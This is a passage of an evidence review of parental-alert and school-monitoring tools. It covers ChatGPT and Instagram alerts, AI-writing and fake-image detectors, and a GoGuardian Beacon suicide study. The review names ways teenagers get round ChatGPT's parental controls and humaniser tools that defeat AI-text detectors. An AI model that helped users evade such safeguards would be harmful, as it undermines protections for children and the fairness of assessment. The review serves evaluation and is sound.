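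All eight categories were associated with a later severe alert. Cyberbullying content made up 1.97% of activity among the 227 students and 0.96% among the others. Depression had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 1.82, meaning that the odds of a severe alert were roughly 82% higher for each 2.7-fold increase in the share of depression content. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) When the researchers put all eight categories into one model, only depression, profanity and sexual content were still clearly associated with a severe alert. Students with flags in five or more categories had 79 times the odds of a severe alert that students with none had (95% confidence interval 34 to 180).

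The outcome in this study is itself a Bark alert, so the 79 does not prove that Bark can spot children at risk. Bark's classifiers produced both the earlier flags and the severe alert, from the same accounts. A student who writes grim stories full of swearing could trigger several minor categories and then the severe one without ever being in danger. Trained reviewers confirmed each severe alert, which would have removed some of these errors, but they could judge only what the student had written.

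The study also could not measure how many at-risk students Bark missed. A student who attempted suicide that winter without mentioning it on a school account would have had no severe alert, and could have been used as a comparison student. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no hospital records or other health data, and knew of no work that had linked such records to young people's online activity. To validate the alerts, researchers would need outcome data from a source other than Bark, such as records of emergency visits for self-harm, for students with and without alerts.

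Even on its own terms, the 79-fold difference is weak as a prediction. About one student in 22,000 had a severe alert in those ten months. The rate among students with no flagged categories must have been lower, so the rate in the highest-risk group, those with five or more, was below 79 in 22,000, or about one in 280.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that a school may learn more by looking at a student's whole pattern of activity than by reacting to single messages. Students with a severe alert had, on average, more flagged activity beforehand than their classmates. The researchers could see the order in which events actually happened, which surveys that rely on teenagers' memories can't show.

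### What triggers an alert from ChatGPT, Instagram or Character.AI

Companies that run a chatbot or a social network can alert parents without installing anything on the child's phone. OpenAI introduced its alerts in September 2025. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes alerts for signs of serious self-harm concerns and for a ban on the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence, a trigger OpenAI added later. A conversation about violence that doesn't lead to a ban therefore produces no alert.

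When software detects a worrying prompt, a small team of trained reviewers decides whether there are signs of acute distress or grounds for a ban. If so, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification. It describes the kind of concern and, for self-harm, links to sources of help. Parents can't read the conversation.

OpenAI's help page does not mention eating disorders, although the company promised notifications about them when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. When a writer for BrightCanary asked ChatGPT what parents would be notified about, the chatbot listed several things that the page does not, including grooming and attempts to reach explicit content (BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*).

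Instagram's alerts have a narrower trigger, which is several searches about suicide or self-harm in quick succession. A parent who tests the feature with a single search and gets no alert therefore can't tell whether it works. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

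BrightCanary's *How Parents Can Monitor AI Companion Apps* listed a Parental Insights feature but no self-harm alerts for Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The guide predates OpenAI's September 2025 launch and comes from a company that sells monitoring, so parents should check Character.AI's current settings. In Elsa's November 2026 comparison of five apps, only AirDroid read Character.AI conversations.

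### Whether ChatGPT's alerts arrive

The most thorough outside test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its researchers report sending more than 4,000 prompts. They ran one set in July and early August, then repeated it on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched.

*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a parent's account received two notifications across 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the psychiatrists were deciding when the chatbot should offer something like a hotline number, and OpenAI sets a higher bar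 for telling a parent. One notification may also cover many prompts from the same account. But neither alert was repeated as the sensitive conversations went on, which is harder to excuse.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert, so the chance of an alert in such a conversation is probably below a quarter. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so Common Sense Media suggested that the system depends more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

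OpenAI disputes the findings. It told reporters that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours because it first checks the parent's identity. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending notifications in less than an hour. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. This doesn't settle the dispute, because that could still be within the several hours OpenAI says linking can take.

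A better test would link a batch of new accounts, wait a week, and then hold the same explicit conversation on those accounts and on accounts with a long history. If only the older accounts produced alerts, Common Sense Media's explanation, account history, would be right. If both did, the linking delay would probably explain the original result. Either way, parents who link accounts because they are worried tonight can't count on an alert before morning.

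Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, takes money from philanthropy and from technology companies, including makers of some products it evaluates. It says it keeps full editorial independence. Common Sense Media also helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls, according to Consumer Reports. These ties would more likely soften its verdict than make it harsher, though a group that campaigns for child safety also gains attention from finding failures.

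An earlier test, described in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, came from the Family Online Safety Institute, an advocacy group. In November 2025, Zhu used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in age checks, delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases inside the chat. The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it doesn't show how the current product performs.

Faster alerts are possible when the service has staff ready to act. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to AI Chatbots and Mental Health Support* describes tests in which researchers simulated psychiatric crises on two mental health apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar. In these tests, a real person reached the guardian by phone within 15 minutes of the first sign of a crisis, but Alongside failed to flag at least one message about suicidal thoughts. Both apps serve far fewer children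 than ChatGPT, which has over a billion weekly users, and offering the same response there would be much more expensive.

OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for its alerts, only the reminder that "No system is perfect". The company could measure one by having clinicians read a random sample of teenagers' conversations, as clinicians did with 600 conversations from the Ash chatbot, and count the cases the system missed.

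### How a teenager can avoid the controls

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. Consumer Reports lists less noticeable ways for a teenager to avoid the controls, including opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. If parents never link an account, the teenager still gets the teen protections but no one receives notifications, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

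Teenagers can also give a false age. OpenAI uses a model that estimates a user's age from signs such as conversation topics and hours of use, and it is supposed to move suspected minors into the teen version. Common Sense Media tested accounts registered as adults over many days, and none switched, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The researchers tried only some patterns of use, so the model may work with others, but parents can't assume it will catch a false birth date.

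The monitoring app Bark requires a code to change its settings or remove it, but it can't read a friend's phone or a service it doesn't support. Using a second ChatGPT account on a monitored Android phone should not evade it, because Bark reads the chats on the device.

### Fragments of many services, or one conversation whole

| | Monitoring app such as Bark | Alerts from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
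| What it can read | Parts of more than 30 services on the child's phone | Whole conversations on the linked account, from any device |
| What parents receive | The flagged snippet | The kind of concern, without the conversation |
| Delay | 35 to 40 minutes in one Android test; often hours on an iPhone | Under an hour promised; no alert at all in many tests |
| Ways round it | Another device, or a service it doesn't read | Another account, logged-out use or a false age |

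Because an app reads many services, it can connect a cruel message on Snapchat with a search made ten minutes later. But it may have only part of each conversation, and Elsa's team saw alerts whose snippets misrepresented what the testers had written. Parents can at least see the words and ask about them. But Bark concedes in an open letter that no system will ever have zero false positives, and that a mistaken alert may show a parent private material they didn't need to see.

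OpenAI's reviewers should be able to judge a message better by reading the surrounding conversation, which shows whether the teenager is writing a story. But software isn't always more accurate when it analyzes a whole conversation. The cyberbullying classifiers published by Ma and colleagues correctly classified 82% of single messages but only 68% of whole conversations, although the two tasks used different kinds of model. OpenAI has also admitted that its safety guardrails, which govern what the chatbot writes rather than its alerts to parents, become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

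A false alarm from OpenAI reveals less about the teenager than one from Bark, but it leaves parents with a frightening message that they can check only by asking the teenager. It is also harder for parents to tell whether OpenAI has missed something. Parents who get no alerts from Bark for a month can plant test material on a spare phone to see whether it still works. A new ChatGPT test account may produce no alerts for reasons that don't apply to their child's account, so parents can learn very little from a lack of alerts on either one.

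A family with an Android phone can use both a monitoring app's alerts and OpenAI's own notifications for ChatGPT, and each will sometimes catch what the other misses. Alerts about chatbot conversations from Bark, Qustodio and AirDroid work only on Android, so families with iPhones have to rely mainly on OpenAI's notifications for ChatGPT.

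## Testing detectors of AI-written text and fake images

AI-writing detectors are easier to test than monitoring apps. Testers can measure how often a detector flags honest work by giving it essays from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because people almost certainly wrote them. They can also have a chatbot write essays and count how many the detector misses. Researchers have done both on a large scale, so much more is known about these detectors' error rates than about those of self-harm alerts.

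### Predictability, trained classifiers and watermarks

The older detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its prose contains few surprises for another language model. The detector calculates the average surprise:

average surprise = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N words, of log P(word, given the words before it)

P is the probability that the detector's own language model assigned to the next word in the text. A word's surprise is −log P, and perplexity, the term in most of the literature, is the exponential of the average surprise. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the surprise varies across the text.

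Formal human prose is predictable too. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured average surprise in Czech text, where a lower score means more predictable writing. Text by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.1, and human writing from newspapers, magazines and books scored 3.3. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT scored 2.3, so a detector that relied on predictability alone could not easily distinguish them from a chatbot's text.

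Newer detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram uses a classifier that does not rely on perplexity, and repeatedly retrains it on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. Originality.ai also uses a trained classifier, while GPTZero describes its method in terms of perplexity and burstiness. A trained classifier can fail badly on writing unlike its training examples. The simplest one that Al Ali and colleagues built uses word frequencies. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts of the kind it was trained on, but 80% of the old thesis abstracts.

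Watermarks work differently, because the company that runs the AI model adds them as the text is written. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Honest writers know nothing about the key, so about half their words fall in the favoured half. If 140 words of a 200-word text do, the odds of that happening by chance are below one in ten million, whatever the writer's style. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to text from Gemini. But a watermark reveals only text from models that carry it, and thorough rewording removes it, so a school can't treat its absence as proof of honest work. OpenAI has held back a detection tool of its own, partly out of concern for students writing in a second language, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*

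### How often detectors flag honest work

Sellers advertise very low false positive rates. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram reports a rate of 0.004% for its own detector on academic essays, or one in 25,000, and quotes 0.51% from a white paper by its rival Turnitin. Pangram calculates that a university receiving 100,000 papers a year would get 4 false flags at the first rate and about 500 at the second. Turnitin has also given a rate of 4% for single sentences. At that rate, a human-written essay of 30 sentences would contain about one wrongly flagged sentence on average, but the sentence rate is a poor guide to how often whole essays are flagged.

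Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a matching passage for each. With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. RoBERTa, an older free detector, flagged 95% of the human passages.

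Epoch AI repeated the test with versions of the detectors available in June 2026 and 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were among the 165 passages of fiction. Its 0.1% rate in the earlier test is therefore of little use to a creative writing teacher.

Neither test used students' work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) comes closer, with 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each containing about five essays. The applications from 2020 to 2022 were written before applicants were likely to have used ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly gave its strictest verdict to 0.1% to 0.3% of these older essays, depending on the year, and Pangram wrongly gave its own to 0.1% or less.

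Those are good results, but they don't confirm Pangram's advertised rate of one in 25,000, or 0.004%. On average, Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI for 0.3% of the older applicants. Each applicant had five essays, so Pangram falsely flagged at least one essay in about 1,700, some 15 times the advertised rate. The version tested may differ from the one behind the advertisement, and Pangram had coursework in mind, not applicants' essays. To confirm the 0.004% rate, a buyer would need to test about 75,000 honest essays and get no false flags.

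How a school interprets a detector's labels matters more than which detector it uses. Both detectors can also label text "mixed", meaning partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted that verdict as a flag, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. By that count, 12% of applicants in 2022 would have had at least one essay wrongly flagged. A school that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating will therefore get much less accurate results.

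Other detectors do far worse. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested several products on human-written texts, and some made no mistakes while others failed on every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A teacher who uses the first free detector in the search results may be using one of those that failed.

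None of the researchers above tested Turnitin, which many universities already use to check for plagiarism, and the company declined to make its detector available to Bloomberg for testing. The good results for Pangram and GPTZero don't apply to Turnitin's detector, and the 0.51% figure is still the company's own.

### Which AI-written text gets through

Plain chatbot prose is now easy to detect. Epoch AI gave three AI models short prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram detected all 297 of the resulting passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

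Students can easily make AI-written text much harder to detect, for example by giving a model five of their old essays to imitate. When Epoch AI showed the same models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in that style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the resulting texts. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter.

Short texts can lead detectors to flag human writing as AI-written and to miss AI writing. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews of about 80 words, even with the threshold that suited it best. Originality.ai gave an error message instead of a score for some passages under 50 words. All of these products are therefore poorly suited to checking a one-paragraph homework answer.

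Detection also depends on which AI model wrote the text. With the threshold at 0.5, Originality.ai missed 3% of the passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) showed in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that new models cause new detection failures. They had 23 AI models released between 2023 and 2026 each rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, then trained detectors on the results.

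A detector trained on the model it was judging caught almost everything. One trained only on OpenAI's earlier models caught 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5, and one trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 4% of those by Meta's newer Muse-Glimmer. Most other new models caused few problems. Detectors failed when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from its predecessors', so a detector can work well for a year and then fail within a week. Running all 23 detectors together fixed the problem but wrongly flagged one in eight human-written abstracts.

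Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. The same version had caught every plain AI passage in Epoch AI's test. The newer model explains part of the difference, and the task probably does too, because these rewrites started from a human abstract and kept its content.

It is also unclear what counts as a false alarm when people use AI to rewrite their own work. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked an AI model to polish 642 published abstracts and ran the results through two detectors. Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero between 38% and 49%, depending on when the abstracts were published. A student whose school allows AI help with wording could be accused because of that help.

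Karr and colleagues describe this as a penalty on honest editing. But their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flags the result has correctly found AI wording. Whether the student did anything wrong depends on the school's rules, which the software doesn't apply.

They also ran the AI texts through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors, after which the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely resistant to another humaniser, StealthGPT, which defeated GPTZero about half the time. The two results are compatible because they concern different tools a year apart. A seller's claim to catch humanised text applies only to the humanisers it has tested.

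The table puts these results for the two strongest detectors together.

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Honest published prose, about 500 words | 0% | 0% |
| Honest admissions essays, strictest verdict | 0.1% or less | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| AI text from a short prompt | 100% | 99% |
| AI text imitating a given author | 90% | 89% |
| Human abstract polished by AI | 64% to 80% | 38% to 49% |
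| AI text after Undetectable AI | 2% to 3% | 4% |

Detectors will probably flag text copied straight from a chatbot but miss text that a student has run through a paid humaniser. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a student did the work.

### Twenty thousand essays

In a hypothetical school system, students hand in 20,000 essays a year, 10% of them written by AI. A detector that catches 80% of the AI-written essays correctly flags 1,600 of 2,000. The number of essays it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate among the 18,000 essays students wrote themselves.

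| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 1% |
| 1% | 180 | 10% |
| 4% | 720 | 31% |

Flags for AI-written essays are correct far more often than self-harm alerts with similar error rates, because AI-written essays are thousands of times more common than messages from children in danger. The share of essays written by AI may even be higher than 10%. In 2025, GPTZero gave 29% of the admissions essays its strictest verdict of AI-written, though the programme forbade AI.

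Even so, at a false-flag rate of 1%, 180 honest essays lead to accusations. The risk also grows with each essay a student writes. If errors are independent, someone who writes 20 honest essays has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1%, and 56% at 4%.

A detector's errors on one student's essays may not be independent, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next. In the extreme case, one student in a hundred would write in a way that the detector always flags. Over 20 essays each, that student would be falsely accused 20 times and the other 99 never. The average error rate would still be 1%, but the repeated flags would look like proof that the student habitually used AI.

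The admissions data allow a rough check of whether false flags fall repeatedly on the same people. Pangram wrongly labeled 2.8% of the 2022 essays "mixed" or AI. If the errors were independent, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one wrongly flagged, and 12% did, so the errors were only slightly concentrated. But five essays from one application are weaker evidence than years of schoolwork, and a school can check whether its detector repeatedly flags the same students.

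Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers first choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, then set each detector's threshold to meet it, and only then compare how much AI text each one misses. In their test, Pangram still caught nearly all AI text at a limit of 0.5%, while the other detectors missed more under strict limits. This order makes sense for schools because they must first decide openly how many honest students they are willing to accuse.

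### Writers whose first language is not English

In the best-known criticism of these detectors, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American students' essays, according to Al Ali and colleagues. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors.

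Limited vocabulary probably caused the false flags, since common words in common patterns are predictable. False flags fell sharply when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the Chinese students' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and rose when they had it simplify the Americans' words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes both experiments.

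Newer tests of leading products have not found the same gap. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among applicants who submitted English-test scores. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on Czech text, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Learners' texts were less predictable to the language model than native speakers' texts because of their grammatical mistakes.

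Free detectors remain unreliable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics from 2018 to 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the detectors that measured predictability most directly did worst. They also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor, which had the same author and argument. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%.

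These results don't show that the problem is solved for schools, because applicants to a competitive master's programme write more fluent English than a 13-year-old who arrived in the country last year. A school with many such pupils could run the detector on essays they wrote by hand in class and count how many it wrongly flags before using it on homework.

### The Workado case

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its AI Content Detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and others. It also advertised that the tool would "even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had not built, trained or tested the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use.

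The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised their result for academic text to customers who mostly checked marketing copy. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing of that kind was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written part.

The FTC also described the second figure inaccurately. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose text, and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is recall, the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The advertised 98.3% was still far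 from true for Workado's customers.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025 by three votes to none. Under the terms set out in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company may not make any claim about how well an AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence and notify customers by email. Workado must also post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

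A school should ask any seller whether it tested the product on the kind of text that students hand in. A rate measured on published research abstracts is weak evidence of how the product will perform on eighth-grade book reports.

### What schools do with a flag

Institutions have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector in 2023. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that teaching centres at the University of Iowa and Northern Illinois University have warned staff against relying on such tools. By contrast, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one category of submissions with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 papers, 18% of that category, without review.

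People still suspect AI when the software is switched off. The master's programme studied by Isley and colleagues used no detector on its applications, yet applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than similar applicants without them. The researchers therefore asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have picked out the AI one about 70% of the time. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classed about a third as human. A teacher's hunch is better than chance but much less reliable than a good detector, and students can't check how often it is wrong.

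Running a second detector may not settle whether a student who denies using AI is telling the truth, because detectors often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 study, reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. Either detector could be wrong about those 108, so a second verdict of "human" helps the student only a little. Two matching flags aren't independent proof of AI use either, because both detectors may react to the same formal style.

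The student's own records are better evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, the document's revision history, any AI use the student has disclosed, and how the student explains the work. A revision history that shows a file growing over three evenings, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, is hard to fake, and the student can easily share it. Students who write by hand or in a program that keeps no history have no such record, so a school that wants to use these records should tell students before the first assignment to keep them.

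A detector's verdict also depends on exactly what text the teacher submits. Before running their detectors, Isley and colleagues removed page headers and essay questions that applicants had left in their files. This changed the verdict for 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An accused student has reason to ask what text the teacher pasted in and which version of the product judged it. Within weeks, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, so a school that keeps only the score may be unable to reproduce it by the time of an appeal.

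Gaba and De Cristofaro studied 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in schools from late 2022 to 2024. Students' posts expressed negative emotion 19 percentage points more often when they mentioned detectors, a larger gap than among teachers' posts. Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and people who have been accused are more likely to post, so this is evidence of distress but not of how common false accusations are. Gaba and De Cristofaro argue that schools should assess the process of writing instead, for example through work done in class. That takes more of teachers' time, but it shows whether the student understands the essay, which a detector can't do.

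### Fake images and voices

There is far less public evidence on detectors of synthetic images and audio for schools than on detectors of text. In 2024, Workado added an image detector that it said examined pixels, smoothness and other patterns typical of AI pictures. The FTC's order covers the company's claims about images and video as well as text.

Detectors of fake images and audio look for small statistical traces that a generator leaves in the pixels or the sound. They should work less well on new generators, which may leave different traces, just as new language models use different vocabulary. They should also work less well on pictures sent through messaging apps, which compress them and discard much of the fine detail where the traces lie. Taking a screenshot of a forwarded picture removes still more detail, and a phone line does the same to a cloned voice. A detector's accuracy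 on unaltered files from a known generator is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a picture that has passed through several group chats. A school would learn more from results on compressed files and on generators released after the detector was trained.

Some companies' image generators also add an invisible watermark or a signed record of the file's origin when they create an image. A verified mark is strong evidence that the image is synthetic, but many generators add no mark and a screenshot strips the signed record, so an unmarked image may still be synthetic.

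A detector is of little use for fake nude images of pupils, even when it works. The girl in the picture usually knows that she never posed for it, and the harm comes from classmates sharing it. If the detector wrongly labelled the picture as real, the result would seem to contradict her and make things worse. Staff who upload the picture to a detection website would also be sending a sexual image of a child to another company.

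The nudity classifiers in monitoring software detect bare skin but don't distinguish real pictures from fake ones. Fake nudes also mostly spread through private apps that school monitoring doesn't reach.

Getting the picture taken down helps. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, runs a free service called Take It Down, which creates a digital fingerprint of the image on the child's own device. Participating platforms use the fingerprint to find copies, so nobody has to send the picture itself. A US federal law of the same name makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither the service nor the law requires anyone to first prove that the picture is fake.

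## Judging whether monitoring prevents suicide, violence or bullying

A correct self-harm alert can still leave a child no safer. The school may already know about the child, nobody may read the alert in time, the counsellor may have no therapist to refer the child to, or the help may not work. Precision and recall measure only whether the software flagged the right messages, so a seller who claims to prevent suicide needs evidence that the software reduces deaths, attempts or injuries.

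### What a convincing study needs

Schools that buy monitoring software differ from schools that don't in ways that could affect a comparison between them. Some have just lost a student, and others have more money or a counselling director who pushes for every kind of prevention. A state could even out these differences by choosing at random which districts get the software first. If it pays for software in 200 districts, it could have 100 start this year and the rest in two years, and researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime.

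A study of whether monitoring prevents suicide, violence or bullying has to measure those outcomes with a source other than the software, such as death certificates, hospital records of self-harm or anonymous student surveys. The 2021 study of Bark's school alerts took its outcome from the software.

A study also needs enough cases, and suicide is rare. If 7 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, a study would need about 2.8 million students in each group for one year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26% reduction. It would compare roughly 195 deaths with 144. To detect a 10% reduction, it would need about 21 million students in each group. No single district can run such a study, though a large seller might come close by pooling data from its customers.

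In September 2025 GoGuardian began offering a free 90-day trial of Beacon so that schools could "evaluate the solution's impact firsthand". A district of 5,000 students would have about 0.09 suicides on average in 90 days. Staff can use the trial to learn how many alerts arrive and how many are wrong, but not whether Beacon prevents deaths.

### The GoGuardian Beacon preprint

The main evidence that a school monitoring product reduces suicide is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, an April 2025 preprint (a paper posted before journal review). The researchers compared suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 control counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap was still significant after adjusting for demographic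 and regional differences.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. The invented rates below, in deaths per 100,000 young people a year, show how it works.

| | 2018–19 | 2021–22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon counties | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Other counties | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 |

The comparison assumes that without Beacon, the Beacon counties would have followed the other counties and reached 11. They reached 8, which is 27% lower. A third of that gap comes from a rise in the other counties and the rest from a fall in the Beacon counties, but a reader can't work out that split from the headline percentage alone.

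The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. Their similar rates before the pandemic give some support for that assumption. But the data begin in 2018, and two pre-pandemic years are too few to show whether the rates of such a rare event were already diverging.

Selection is a bigger worry, because counties with *sustained* use are those whose schools kept the product. Districts with stable funding and enough counsellors to answer the alerts are more likely to keep it, and they might have had fewer suicides anyway. A district that lost a student to suicide despite Beacon may have dropped it and so left the group. The study also covers only 1,301 of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States, so readers need to know why the others were left out.

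In January 2020, GoGuardian announced a free version of Beacon for every school that used its Admin web filter. Some control counties may therefore have had Beacon in their schools, which would make any real benefit look smaller than it is.

The smaller the counties, the more easily chance could explain the reduction. If each of the 65 counties had 5,000 people aged 10 to 24, there would be about 72 suicides in total over two years at the 2021 national rate of 11 per 100,000, and a 26.4% reduction would mean 19 fewer. A single death in a county of that size raises its two-year rate from zero to 10 per 100,000 a year, so a few deaths can change the average considerably. If the counties were of average size, with about 20,000 young people each, the reduction would be about 75 deaths, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

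The CDC's public database also hides county counts between one and nine, and most counties have fewer than ten youth suicides a year. The researchers must have used restricted data or filled the gaps in some way, and that choice could affect the result.

The pandemic could have produced the gap too. Schools bought monitoring software while students were at home on school laptops, and some places kept schools closed much longer than others. A National Bureau of Economic Research study, quoted by The Post Millennial, linked the return from online to in-person teaching with a rise in teenage suicides of as much as 18%, but found no such link at ages 19 to 25. If counties that stayed remote longer were also more likely to adopt Beacon, they would have had fewer suicides in early 2021 whether or not the software worked. Adjusting for demographics and region would not fully remove that difference.

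The size of the effect is hard to believe given who was monitored. GoGuardian states that Beacon reviews activity on school-issued devices. If students with these devices would have accounted for half of a county's youth suicides, a 26.4% fall across the county would require a 53% fall among those students. If their share was 40%, it would require a 66% fall, and if it was 25%, even preventing every death among them would not be enough. The share could well be low, because US statistics on youth suicide usually cover ages 10 to 24, and more than half of the deaths in that range are among people over 18, most of whom have left school.

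The software might protect some young people it doesn't monitor. *Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers*, a study of South Carolina records, found that a peer's death by self-harm raised the probability of a self-harm diagnosis by nearly 50%, while deaths from assault or traffic accidents produced no comparable rise. Preventing one death may therefore prevent others. Monitored students would then need to account for a smaller fall, though probably not small enough to make 53% or 66% plausible.

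GoGuardian has an obvious interest in the result and almost certainly supplied the usage data, since nobody else would know which schools had used Beacon steadily. Its announcement credits "researchers" (GoGuardian, 2025), but a footnote reads "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data". Either company staff took part or the footnote copies the abstract. The September 2025 press release cites an April 2025 medRxiv preprint under a different title, "Association Between Student Suicide Risk and GoGuardian Beacon Alerts". A district that hears the 26% figure in a sales meeting should ask to see the paper, and ask who employs its authors and who funded the study.

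The researchers write that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian acknowledges this but goes further than they do, saying the findings "strongly suggest" that tools like Beacon may play a meaningful role in prevention. The preprint is a good reason to run a better study, but it is weak evidence that Beacon cut suicides by a quarter.

### Neosho, Missouri

GoGuardian's press release about Neosho cites a suicide rate "30 times" the national rate but omits the number of deaths. GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* (2024) reports eight suicides in four years among nearly 5,000 students.

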